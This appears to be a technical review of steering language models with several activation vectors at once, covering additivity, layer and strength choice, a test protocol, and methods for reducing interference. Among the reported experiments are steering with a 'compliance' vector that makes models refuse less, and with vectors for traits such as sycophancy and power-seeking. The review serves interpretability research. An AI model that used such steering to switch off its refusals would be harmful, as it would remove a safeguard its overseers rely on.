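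The size of the change also matters. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the first-order residual fell in eight of nine settings. This fits the second-order formula, in which interactions shrink faster than single effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, likewise found that gradients closely predict the effect of steering in small steps. But the steering test used strengths between 0.34 and 1.12, all within the features' natural range, so excessive strength isn't an obvious cause of its high residual.

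A fair comparison would add and remove the same features at one layer and record the same logits on the same prompts. Until someone does this, we can't compare 0.02 and 0.64 directly, because they measure different things.

### Costs and limits

Testing 1,000 prompts with 384 subsets each takes 384,000 runs of the layers after the intervention. The steering test needed about 1.4 million one-token answers. Small combinations take much less compute, because one can run every subset without fitting anything. Two vectors need four runs per prompt, three need eight and five need 32.

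Methods that explain a model's output by masking parts of its input suggest ways to test larger sets with fewer runs. *ContextCite* (2024) fits a linear model with few non-zero effects, and in one case needed only 32 runs for 98 sentences. *SPEX* (2025) relies on most interactions being close to zero, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) finds the important ones by fitting decision trees to randomly masked runs. Whether steering effects are sparse enough for these methods is an open question. Fitting every pair in a whole dictionary is impractical, since 32,768 features form more than 500 million pairs. *PolySAE* (2026) avoids that problem by restricting interactions to a small subspace, but its pair terms help reconstruct activations and don't predict behaviour.

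The residual also depends on the score. Probabilities can't go above 1, so effects on them shrink near that limit. *ContextCite* fits the log-odds for this reason. In the prediction loss, even two parts of a single feature's contribution may not add up. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split contributions into a part along the main direction of variation in the activations and a part at right angles to it. For 50 features in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the parts separately raised the loss by a total of 0.73, compared with 0.83 for removing the features whole. In Pythia-6.9B, the corresponding figures were 2.23 and 1.99.

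The residual can be low even when a weak effect is lost completely. Suppose one feature raises a score from 0 to 10, another raises it from 0 to 1, and both together give 10. The second feature has no effect when the first is present, but the first-order residual is only 0.003 because the strong feature causes nearly all the variation. Conversely, if none of the features has much effect, a tiny interaction can give a large residual. The interaction itself, in the units of the score, is therefore worth reporting alongside the residual.

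The residual also depends on the number of features. In Gemma-3 1B, the residual for comparing numbers rose gradually from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20. For steering, it rose from 0.26 with six features to 0.66 with ten, then varied between 0.58 and 0.81 as more were added. The changes between individual steering estimates are unreliable because these estimates used only 384 combinations, and the one for 16 features was 0.78, compared with 0.64 in the larger test.

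The residual also depends on the prompt. The additive model's rank fidelity was 0.929 on the tenth of Llama prompts with the highest residuals, compared with 0.979 on the tenth with the lowest. Changing a prompt's format can also alter which features are active. For all 1,000 prompts tested in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper shifted feature activity more, on average, than small local edits did.

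For the German and brevity vectors, this means making the four runs on many prompts in the format the final system will use. Language and length need separate scores, because a strong effect on one could otherwise hide the loss of the other. The log-odds that the first word is German would work as the language score, but length can be measured only after the model has written the whole reply.

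## Setting layers and strengths when steering with several vectors

The outcome of those four runs depends on the layer where each vector is added and how strong the vector is. Early experiments on adding several vectors led to different conclusions about whether it works, and they used different layers and strengths.

### Why early results disagreed

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours at once: myopia, agreeableness, wealth seeking, opposition to immigration and sycophancy. They made a vector for each behaviour from two-choice questions, merged the five by summing or averaging them, and added or subtracted the result at layer 15. Only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction. For opposition to immigration, adding the merged vector generally had the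 opposite of the intended effect. The sycophancy vector had barely worked even alone.

They had more success with one vector at each of layers 11 to 15. The vectors for myopia and wealth seeking then had about as much effect as they did alone, but those for agreeableness and opposition to immigration had weaker and more erratic effects. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

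Steering at separate layers may have helped, but the strength of each vector changed too, because averaging five vectors leaves each with a fifth of its strength. Van der Weij and colleagues also tried only eight versions of the merged vector, compared with 81 strengths between −2 and 2 for the separate ones. A merged vector might have done better at another strength in that range.

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports success in steering format and length together. Its vectors come from comparing requests with and without a written instruction, such as one to use only lower case. When the prompt omitted the instruction, a format vector alone raised the share of replies that followed it from about 10% to about 30%. Kang and colleagues describe the combined test as a side experiment on one model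 and a small set of prompts, with each vector applied at its own layer.

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered models toward a language and a second property, such as informality, at the same time. Their method adjusts each vector's strength at every token, and it steered strongly only at the first few tokens. The language vector's strength fell once the reply contained a few complete words in the target language, presumably because those words already made the model likely to continue in it. A constant strength may therefore be higher than most of the reply needs.

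### Tuning each vector separately

Kang and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement by finding a good layer and strength for each vector alone, then using those settings when combining the vectors. They tested two sizes each of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, with vectors for nine languages, conciseness and compliance. The compliance vector makes a model less likely to refuse. They tried four layers and five strengths for each vector. The table gives the settings they chose for language and conciseness.

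| Model | Language layer | Language strength | Conciseness layer | Conciseness strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16 | 4 | 36 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 40 | 22 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12 | 80 | 28 | 80 |

Language steering worked best about a fifth of the way through each model, and conciseness steering a little before the middle. At the latest layer tested, language steering scored close to zero at every strength, so increasing the strength didn't compensate for a poor choice of layer. Strengths are not comparable between model families because their activations differ in scale. Three of the chosen strengths (the 8 and both 80s) were the highest tried, so the best values may be higher.

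To score a combination, they took the harmonic mean of its average scores for each property and for relevance. For language and conciseness, this is

3 / (1/language + 1/conciseness + 1/relevance)

The harmonic mean of the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 is 0.66, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. If any score is zero, the harmonic mean is also zero.

However, averaging each score over replies before taking the harmonic mean can hide a complete failure to combine the two behaviors. Suppose half the replies are in German but no shorter than usual, while the other half are in English and 90% shorter. If all are relevant, the average scores for German, shortness and relevance are 0.5, 0.45 and 1. Their harmonic mean is 0.57, even though the share of replies that are both German and short is zero.

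The baseline was a prompt that asked for the same properties. Steering for language and compliance together beat this baseline on average in all four models, most clearly in Llama-3.1-70B. Steering for language and conciseness generally did worse than the baseline, and the results varied more between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst on that pair and Qwen2.5-14B did best. Steering for all three properties beat prompting in every model, but the results varied more than for either pair.

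This pattern reflects the prompts as much as the vectors. Chat models readily follow a request for a short answer in German, but they often refuse even when told not to, which lowers the baseline whenever compliance is one of the targets. If the prompt can be edited, it is therefore worth asking for a short German answer before trying steering. Prompting and steering can also be combined. Stolfo and colleagues found that adding a format vector when the prompt already contained the instruction improved adherence in two of four models.

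Kang and colleagues conclude that adding several vectors works when each is added at its best layer, but they don't compare this with adding the same vectors at one shared layer. Their three-property test comes closest, because conciseness and compliance had the same best layer, so they added the sum of those two vectors there. That three-property combination still beat prompting, which suggests that sharing a layer doesn't necessarily ruin the result. They also kept the strengths that had worked best for single vectors, so each combination might have scored higher with weaker or stronger steering.

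### Do near-zero cosines explain the pattern?

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal. In their models, language and compliance vectors have cosines close to zero, while language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly at late layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the compliance vector to the language vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosines with the compliance vector.

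This evidence is thin. It covers only two kinds of pair, language with compliance and language with conciseness, and these differ in more than their cosines. Conciseness has a stronger prompt baseline and a stricter score, since a reply half the usual length gets only 0.5. The tests on the nine languages are also not independent, because language vectors have cosines of about 0.6 to 1 with one another at early layers. The overlap between language and conciseness vectors appears late in the model, while both vectors are added in the first half.

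A larger test found only a weak relationship between the cosine of two vectors and the side effect of steering with one on the other's behaviour. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with one of seven behaviour vectors at a time and measured the effect on the other six behaviours. Across seven depths, this gave 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between cosine and side effect was 0.29 with signs kept, but only 0.04 between their absolute values. The cosine therefore weakly predicts which way a second behaviour will move, and barely predicts how far.

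Depth mattered more. When the vector's length was fixed at 20% of a typical activation's, side effects were at least twice as large about 42% of the way through the model as at any other depth tested. Raj didn't add vectors together, so these results are direct evidence about off-target effects but only indirect evidence about combinations. A near-zero cosine is still useful, but it doesn't replace testing the two vectors together.

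### One SAE feature or many?

Steering with SAE features also requires choosing how many to use for each property. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied how to make a model answer from a supplied text that contradicts what it learned in training. Existing methods choose features by their statistical association with answers that follow the text, and may need more than 50 in a single layer. In Gemma-2-9B, some single features corrected more answers than the whole selected set did, and the best feature in layer 30 had a fairly low statistical rank.

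One reason may be that the weaker features take up part of the combined vector's length. If 50 orthogonal directions have equal strengths and only one is useful, its length is 14% of the sum's length. Raising all the strengths to compensate also makes the unwanted changes larger.

Zhang and colleagues select features by steering with each candidate alone and recording which others become more active. They keep the features that many candidates activate, choosing them from the best-performing layer and some earlier layers. For Gemma-2-9B, this left eight features, and steering with all eight worked better than steering with any one alone. Across three models and two datasets, the method's average accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 56.7% for the best older method.

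More than half of that total gain came from Gemma on one dataset, where accuracy rose from 43.0% to 75.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the older method's low accuracy there to its choice of layers. They also used large strengths because they had few features, so the comparison changes the number of features, the layers and the strengths at once. But the smaller set did less damage on questions without a conflict. On the other dataset, the older method lowered Gemma's accuracy on these questions from 100% to 77%, while the smaller set left it at 99%.

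*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), supports using groups of features over single features. They grouped features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B whose activations rise and fall together over a prompt, leaving out those active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens. The resulting groups, or components, included some for countries such as China and others for relations such as "capital of".

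The experiment combined two components by switching off the prompt's own components and amplifying two others. For example, when the prompt asked for China's capital, switching to the components for Nigeria and "language of" made the model answer "English". The table gives the success rates for changing only the concept (a country or word), only the relation, or both. The last column gives the success rate we would expect for changing both if the two changes failed independently.

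| Task | Concept | Relation | Both | Expected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

Combining the changes caused no extra failures for countries, but it lowered the success rate for translation by about ten percentage points. The verb result exceeds the expected rate mainly because one relation, giving a word's first letter, succeeded 79% of the time in combination. Synonyms, antonyms and past tenses almost never worked.

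On country facts, Deng and colleagues also tried steering with only the feature in each component that had the largest effect when removed. Success fell to 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. This is consistent with the Gemma-2-9B result, because the large sets that lost to single features there were chosen by correlation alone, while Deng and colleagues chose components by checking how removing them changed the answers. In both studies, a group whose effects the researchers had tested did better than one feature. However, adding the same components without switching off the prompt's own concept and relation may work less well, because these would still compete with the added ones.

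### Choosing the layer

If a single word can reveal the property, a calculation that takes little compute can narrow the choice of layer. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses it on prompts with known one-word answers, and recommends steering at the layer where the right answer ranks first most often. If the right answer ranks first on fewer than 5% of prompts at every layer, a difference-of-means vector is unlikely to work, while a peak above 10% is promising.

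Across 24 concepts and five models, this peak had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Among concepts above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three. The final layer has to be left out because, for geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the share peaked there but steering had almost no effect.

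The method tends to recommend late layers. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector from London towards Paris at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, but adding it at layer 13 had no effect. Kang and colleagues found the reverse when changing the language. In Raj's study, the best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three models and 63% to 70% through Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks probably explain the difference, because a late vector can directly raise the score of one word, whereas a change of language or style may need many later layers to process the vector.

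For German or brevity, it is therefore safer to choose a layer by testing how well steering works at each one. Raj first tries every layer at strengths of 1 and −1 to find the one with the largest difference in behaviour, then tests nine layers around it at eight non-zero strengths. A classifier that detects the property is a poor substitute for this search, because it can be accurate at layers where steering has no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that steering did nothing.

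The best layer for a vector on its own may not be the best when it is combined with others, so it helps to keep two or three good candidate layers for each vector. If a pair fails, the researcher can then move one vector to another of its candidate layers without restarting the search.

### Choosing the strength

One way to set the strength is to imitate an instruction. Stolfo and colleagues measure how far activations extend along the unit steering vector v when the prompt contains the instruction, and call the average z̄. For a new activation h, they set

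α = z̄ − ⟨h, v⟩

If the average component along v is 9 and the new activation's component is 5, the strength is 4. This brings every activation to the same level along v and avoids pushing further when the property is already present. The method suits format better than length. Length has no single right level, so several fixed strengths were tried for it instead.

When the vectors are at different layers, the rule partly corrects for interference, because ⟨h, v⟩ at the later layer already includes any change the earlier vector caused. If two vectors at the same layer have a positive cosine, calculating both strengths from the same unsteered activation makes them overshoot, because adding each vector also moves the activation along the other.

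The other approach is to limit how much accuracy the model loses on general tests. Raj chooses the strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping the loss on each of three tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To qualify, a strength must keep the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy within the limit on all three tests. Raj then fixes the setting and tests it on new questions.

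There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. "Passed" in the table means the behaviour still changed in the intended direction on new questions and the losses stayed within the limit.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The average change in behaviour was nearly the same on new questions (0.124) as during selection (0.125). Most failures at the strictest limit came from the general tests, possibly in part because of statistical noise. Suppose steering changes whether 5% of 1,500 answers are correct, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change extends about 1.1 points below zero, so a harmless vector would fail the 1-point limit.

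Staying within the limit didn't protect other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on maths word problems fell by 10 points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles. It tended to rise more when the vector was longer relative to the activation.

That relative length is a more useful unit than α for comparing layers and models. For several vectors at one layer, it is

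‖Σ αᵢvᵢ‖ / (average length of h)

If each of k orthogonal vectors has a relative length of 0.1, their sum has a relative length of 0.1√k, or 0.22 for five vectors. To keep the total at 0.1, each strength has to be divided by √k, which leaves 71% of the original strength for two vectors and 45% for five. These strengths are a reasonable first guess, but the combination's effect on the model still needs to be measured. Two vectors that each stay within a 3-point loss limit could together cause a loss of 6 points or more, so the limit has to apply to the combination.

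### A test protocol

The following order makes it possible to tell a bad vector from a bad combination.

1. Choose a score for every target property, a test of relevance and coherence, and a limit on lost ability. Keep some prompts aside for the final test.
2. Run the model unsteered, then with a prompt that asks for all the properties in words. If users will be able to give such instructions, also test prompting and steering together.
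3. Run each vector alone at several layers and strengths, scoring all the targets, and choose a setting within the limit.
4. Run every pair at those settings. In a second run of each pair, replace one vector with a random vector of the same length.
5. Run all the vectors together, first at full strength and then with every strength multiplied by 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5.
6. For any pair that fails, compare a shared layer with separate layers while keeping the relative lengths the same.
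7. Fix the settings and run the baselines, single vectors, pairs and full combination on the prompts kept aside.

Running the model unsteered, with each vector alone, with each pair, and with all the vectors together covers every subset of three vectors and 17 of the 32 subsets of five. For much larger sets, testing random subsets, as Ma and colleagues do, is more practical than testing every pair.

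The main result should be the share of replies that meet all the targets, reported next to the average for each target. A share well below the product of the vectors' individual success rates suggests that the vectors interfere, provided that changing one property doesn't affect how the other is scored. For example, German text may use more tokens than English for the same content, so the brevity of steered German replies should be measured against ordinary German replies.

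Kang and colleagues used 70 prompts per condition. At a true success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to detect moderate interference. With 400 prompts, it would be about 4.5 points. Using the same prompts in every condition also makes the estimated differences between conditions more precise.

The final test should include complete replies, even if the tuning used multiple-choice questions. In Raj's tests on open-ended prompts, the sycophancy vector worked in both directions, but the hallucination vector raised the average hallucination score whether it was added or subtracted. The final test should also include at least one ability that played no part in choosing the strengths.

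### Signs of each kind of failure

Several of these failures can give the same overall score, so the diagnosis depends on comparing conditions and reading replies.

| Failure | Signs | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer | The vector does little at any strength, or breaks the text before its target score rises | Search other layers with that vector alone |
| Wrong direction | Adding the vector lowers its own target score, even without the others | Check the training pairs and the results for individual prompts |
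| Too much total strength | Replies repeat, never end or make no sense, and a random second vector does similar damage | Lower all strengths together |
| Collapse to one answer | The model chooses "A" almost every time, which gives a harmless-looking 50% on balanced questions | Count the answers before calculating the score |
| One property displaces another | One target stays high while the other returns to its unsteered level | Lower the stronger vector or move one of them |
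| Redundant vectors | The pair does no better than its better member, and removing the other changes nothing | Drop the redundant vector |
| Shared side effect | Several single vectors move the same off-target score slightly, and the combination moves it a lot | Replace one of the vectors that contribute to it |
| Hidden loss of ability | Target and relevance scores are good, but a new test of reasoning or knowledge gets worse | Lower the strengths and add that ability to the limit |
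| Misleading average | Each property scores well overall, but few replies have all of them | Score every reply on all targets together |

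## Reducing interference between steering vectors

Lowering a strength or moving a vector to another layer doesn't fix every combination. Other remedies change how the vectors combine, when each one acts or what each one contains. The simplest requires only the Gram matrix from the overlap check.

### Correcting the strengths for overlap

Suppose the German and brevity vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, and we want a push of 1 along each. Adding both at strength 1 gives 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 along each. To get the intended pushes t, we solve

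Gα = t

for the strengths α. Here both strengths come out at 0.625, because 0.625 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 1.

The correction changes the direction of the combined vector only when the targets differ. When the targets are equal, it just shortens the plain sum, which lowering both strengths equally by hand would also do.

| Intended push (German, brevity) | Strengths | Length of the combined vector |
|---|---|---|
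| 1, 1 | 0.625, 0.625 | 1.12 |
| 1, 0 | 1.56, −0.94 | 1.25 |
| 1, −1 | 2.5, −2.5 | 2.24 |

Separating more similar vectors takes larger strengths and a longer combined vector. At a cosine of 0.95, the last row would require strengths of 20 and −20 and a combined vector of length 6.3. The two scaled vectors would mostly cancel, and the remainder would include any error in estimating them.

Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, a common alternative, keeps the first vector and removes its direction from the second. The result depends on which vector comes first. If German comes first, the second vector becomes (v₂ − 0.6v₁)/0.8, and adding both at strength 1 gives 0.25v₁ + 1.25v₂. This pushes by 1 along German and 1.4 along brevity. If brevity comes first, the two numbers swap. The new vectors are at right angles, but the second no longer represents its original property.

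Solving for the strengths can also keep steering from activating an inactive feature. If two orthogonal unit steering vectors each have a cosine of 0.15 with the feature's direction, adding both moves the activation by 0.30 along that direction. Including the direction as a third vector with a target of 0 gives strengths of 1.05, 1.05 and −0.31, and the combined vector is only 2% longer than before. This works for a few known side effects but not for a whole dictionary, because thousands of such conditions leave no direction in which to steer.

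### Setting a level instead of adding

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) make three changes to plain addition. They first clip each vector's range of strengths to an interval around zero where the behaviour score rises steeply from near its lowest to near its highest, then relabel the ends −1 and +1. For a power-seeking vector in Llama 2 7B Chat, the interval ran from about −0.6 to 0.5.

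Like Stolfo and colleagues with format vectors, they also set the activation along each vector to a target level instead of adding a fixed amount. They choose a target between the average activations without and with the behaviour. When vectors overlap, the order matters again, because setting the second level changes the first. If the German and brevity vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and both activations start at zero, setting German to 1 also raises brevity to 0.6. Adding the 0.4 needed to bring brevity to 1 then raises German to 1.24.

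The third change removes this dependence on order. Ogasawara and colleagues write the part of the activation that lies in the span of the steering vectors as a weighted sum

z₁v₁ + … + zₖvₖ

and set all the weights z to their targets, leaving the rest of the activation alone. They call this orthogonalisation, but the vectors keep their original directions. Raising z₁ by 1 adds exactly v₁, as plain addition does, and still moves the activation by 0.6 along v₂. The method makes the weights independent of one another, which isn't the same as solving for the pushes.

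The table gives averages for pairs of behaviours whose vectors had cosines of 0.62 to 0.87. The score is the difference in logits between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one behaviour's score as the strength of the other changes, so lower is better. Range is how much a behaviour's score changes as its own strength goes from −1 to +1.

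| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other behaviour at −1 | Range, other behaviour at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, clipped | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting one level at a time | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set last | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting all the weights together | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement comes from setting levels. Setting them one at a time gives an average sensitivity of 0.67 over the two positions, compared with 0.83 for setting the weights together. Orthogonalisation treats the two behaviours evenly but doesn't reduce overall sensitivity.

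Some of the drop from 1.51 may also come from smaller steps. Before clipping, one unit of plain addition moves the activation the full distance between the two averages, while one unit on the new scale moves it half that distance. The sensitivity of wealth seeking fell from 0.57 to 0.22 even though the vectors for wealth seeking and myopia have a cosine of only 0.03, which leaves almost no overlap to correct.

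Orthogonalisation did better in written replies. On a judge's scale of 0 to 10, setting the weights together gave ranges of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 1.9 and 2.8 for plain addition and less than 0.2 for setting one level at a time. On Qwen3-8B, the multiple-choice range was larger than with plain addition when the other behaviour was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but smaller at +1 (0.38 against 0.62).

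This method doesn't fully resolve the interference between warmth and sycophancy. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered the share of warm answers from 61.5% in the unsteered model to 26.5%. Adding the warmth vector raised it to 30%, and setting both weights raised it to only 43%. Ogasawara and colleagues found hardly any training examples in the warm but unsycophantic region they were steering towards, and changing the coordinates can't create a combination that the model rarely represents.

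### Rotations and conceptors

Addition lengthens the activation, which weakens every other component once the model normalises the stream. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, avoid this by rotating part of the activation. They steer the normalised copy that each attention and MLP block receives, at every layer:

1. For each attribute, take the difference-of-means direction and the main direction in which the individual differences vary around it.
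2. Build one orthonormal basis for the space that all these directions span.
3. Measure the activation's component along each attribute's difference-of-means direction. If it is negative, give the attribute a weight equal to its size. Otherwise give it a weight of zero.
4. Add up the weighted directions to get a target direction. If all the weights are zero, leave the token alone.
5. Rotate the part of the activation inside the joint space onto the target direction, keeping its length, and leave the rest unchanged.

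For example, suppose two attributes have orthogonal directions, and the activation has components of −3 and −4 along them and no other component in the joint space. The target direction is then (0.6, 0.8), and the new components are 3 and 4.

If the components are −3 and 4, only the first attribute gets a weight. The rotation in the published pseudocode then produces components of 5 and 0, which removes the second attribute even though it was already present. The paper's description also allows shrinking the space to one attribute's plane in such cases, which would avoid the problem.

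Ghasemi and colleagues tested tones (such as cautious and concise) and traits (such as empathy and deceptiveness). The table gives average ratings, on a 0 to 10 scale, for steering three attributes at once.

| Attributes | Model | Unsteered | Plain addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Traits | Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Traits | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |
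| Tones | Llama-3.2-3B | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Tones | Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Tones | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |

ORBIT clearly did better than plain addition on traits, but about the same on tones. With three tones, fewer than half of the targeted attributes improved in every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three tones fell by an average of 0.99 points, as it did with plain addition.

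Rotation alone also has a smaller effect than the method's name suggests. The full method includes an optional "boost", which adds a vector for each attribute that has a weight. For pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the average rating was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost. A rotation can only redirect the part of the activation that already lies in the joint space, so it has little effect when that part is small.

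Conceptors, the matrices that Abreu and colleagues (2025) use in place of vectors, have a similar limit. If R is the average of hhᵀ over activations with a property, the conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where a is a constant and I is the identity matrix. Steering replaces h with a multiple of Ch. Along a direction in which the activations have a mean square of s, C multiplies the component by s/(s + a⁻²). It therefore preserves directions that vary a lot when the property is present and shrinks the rest.

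Two conceptors combine through a logical AND. Where they share a principal direction with multipliers c₁ and c₂, the combined multiplier is

c₁c₂ / (c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂)

Two multipliers of 0.9 combine to give 0.82, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.10, so the combination keeps the directions that both properties use. This suits properties that occupy several dimensions. But the conceptor matrix C can't create a component that the activation h lacks, and at n = 4,096 it contains 16.8 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a vector. The direct evidence for combining conceptors is still Postmus and Abreu's comparison on GPT-J, which combined two functions at a time.

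### Strengths that depend on the context

All the remedies so far use the geometry of one layer. Vectors that interact only in later layers need a different correction. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep the steering vectors fixed and train a gate for each one, which calculates its strength from the current activation. At each layer, the strength is

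α = wᵀh + b

where training sets the vector w and the number b. For a model with 32 layers and n = 4,096, that makes about 131,000 trained numbers per attribute.

Each gate first trains alone, on replies that show its attribute. A penalty keeps the gate's strength near the best constant value, since otherwise it can shrink to almost zero. The gates for a combination then train together on replies that show all its attributes, with all the vectors active.

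Joint training can compensate for some interactions in later layers. If an earlier layer has added a brevity vector u, this changes the German gate's input and so changes the German vector's strength by wᵀu. Training can set w so that this change offsets the brevity vector's influence on the German effect. But a gate can only scale its own vector, so if the two vectors together cause a side effect in another direction, adjusting their strengths can't remove it without weakening one of them.

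Gurgurov and colleagues tested 126 language-behaviour pairs on nine models. They report the harmonic mean of the language, behaviour and relevance scores as a percentage.

| Method | Average | German | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.4 | 76.5 | 69.2 | 73.3 |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 | 57.2 | 26.5 | 70.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 71.2 |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | 78.3 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 81.8 |
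| Gates trained jointly | 82.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | 56.3 | 22.4 | 77.9 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | 45.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 |

With three attributes, the jointly trained gates scored at least 80 on every model. They also did less damage to general knowledge. On four tests with two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant-strength vectors.

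The constant-strength baseline is weaker than the best plain addition because it adds each vector at every layer with the same strength, whereas Kang and colleagues added each vector at one well-chosen layer. The method also trains its gates on examples of the exact combination, which makes it closer to fine-tuning than to ordinary steering. None of the five baselines is a model fine-tuned on the same examples, so we don't know how much the steering vectors contribute.

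The directions had low cosine similarity with one another, yet training the gates jointly raised the score by almost 18 points over training them separately. This suggests that the main problem was interaction in later layers. Some of the gain may come from the extra training.

Unexpectedly, after joint training in Llama-3.1-8B, two gates more often had large strengths at the same time, and their signs agreed in 39% of cases, down from 71%. The model therefore often subtracts one vector while adding the other. Gurgurov and colleagues also report that the length of the combined vector, divided by the sum of the two lengths, rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and interpret this as less cancellation. But for orthogonal vectors, which can't cancel, this ratio is 0.71 when both have the same length and rises when one is longer. The change could therefore just mean that one vector is much longer than the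 other more often.

MAT-Steer, by Nguyen and colleagues (2025), trains both the vectors and the gates, and encourages vectors that are nearly orthogonal and act on few tokens. It reportedly improved scores on tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness by 8.5 to 12 percentage points, but two other groups got weaker results. With two traits in Llama-3.1-8B, Ghasemi and colleagues reported ratings of 1.51 for MAT-Steer, 1.42 for the unsteered model and 3.08 for ORBIT. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the second attribute often had little effect. Both groups were promoting a competing method and may have tuned MAT-Steer less carefully than their own, but it does seem hard to train.

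### Learning the combination

K-Steering (Oozeer et al., 2025) replaces fixed steering vectors with a small neural network trained to detect all the attributes from an activation. It moves each activation in the direction that most increases the network's scores for the wanted attributes. Because the network is nonlinear, this direction changes with the activation, and the direction for two attributes together can differ from the sum of their separate directions. This could help with curved representations, which a single vector can't follow.

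The method has done badly in other groups' tests. Gurgurov and colleagues found that it scored below constant-strength addition. When Ghasemi and colleagues tested it with two or three traits, the ratings were close to the unsteered model's. One likely reason is that a detector's output can change without the text changing.

Steering tokens (Radevski et al., 2026) combine behaviours at the model's input. Training the model to imitate its own outputs produces an artificial token for each behaviour and a learned way of combining the tokens. The combined signal passes through every layer, as an instruction in a prompt does, so training on combinations can in principle account for interactions anywhere in the model. None of the comparisons above includes steering tokens, so it is unclear whether they work better than gates or ordinary prompts.

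### Editing what a vector contains

Sometimes interference arises because a single vector contains more than the concept it is named for. For instance, Pan and colleagues' four value vectors share a persona effect, so adding them together would probably include that effect four times. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to split such a vector into parts that one can keep or remove.

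One of their vectors came from the difference between answers to biomedical and general questions. They paired each token's activation in the biomedical answers with the most similar activation from the general answers, subtracted, and trained an SAE with only 16 features on the differences. Training on differences avoids the mismatch that Mayne and colleagues found when an ordinary SAE processes a steering vector. They then steered with each decoder direction, had a language model describe the effect, and kept the directions with clear, distinct meanings.

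At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, this left four parts: cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced in each of 128 replies, then compared the names by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.21 for the original vector and 0.33 for its parts. The parts were also more consistent than the original vector in the other three combinations of model and layer.

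Singular value decomposition (SVD), a simpler method that needs no SAE, did as well or better in three of the four cases. It finds orthogonal directions that account for most of the variation. The SAE's main advantage was that adding features revealed finer concepts, while adding SVD directions didn't.

To remove an unwanted part r from a steering vector v, with both scaled to length 1, they use

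v − ⟨v, r⟩r

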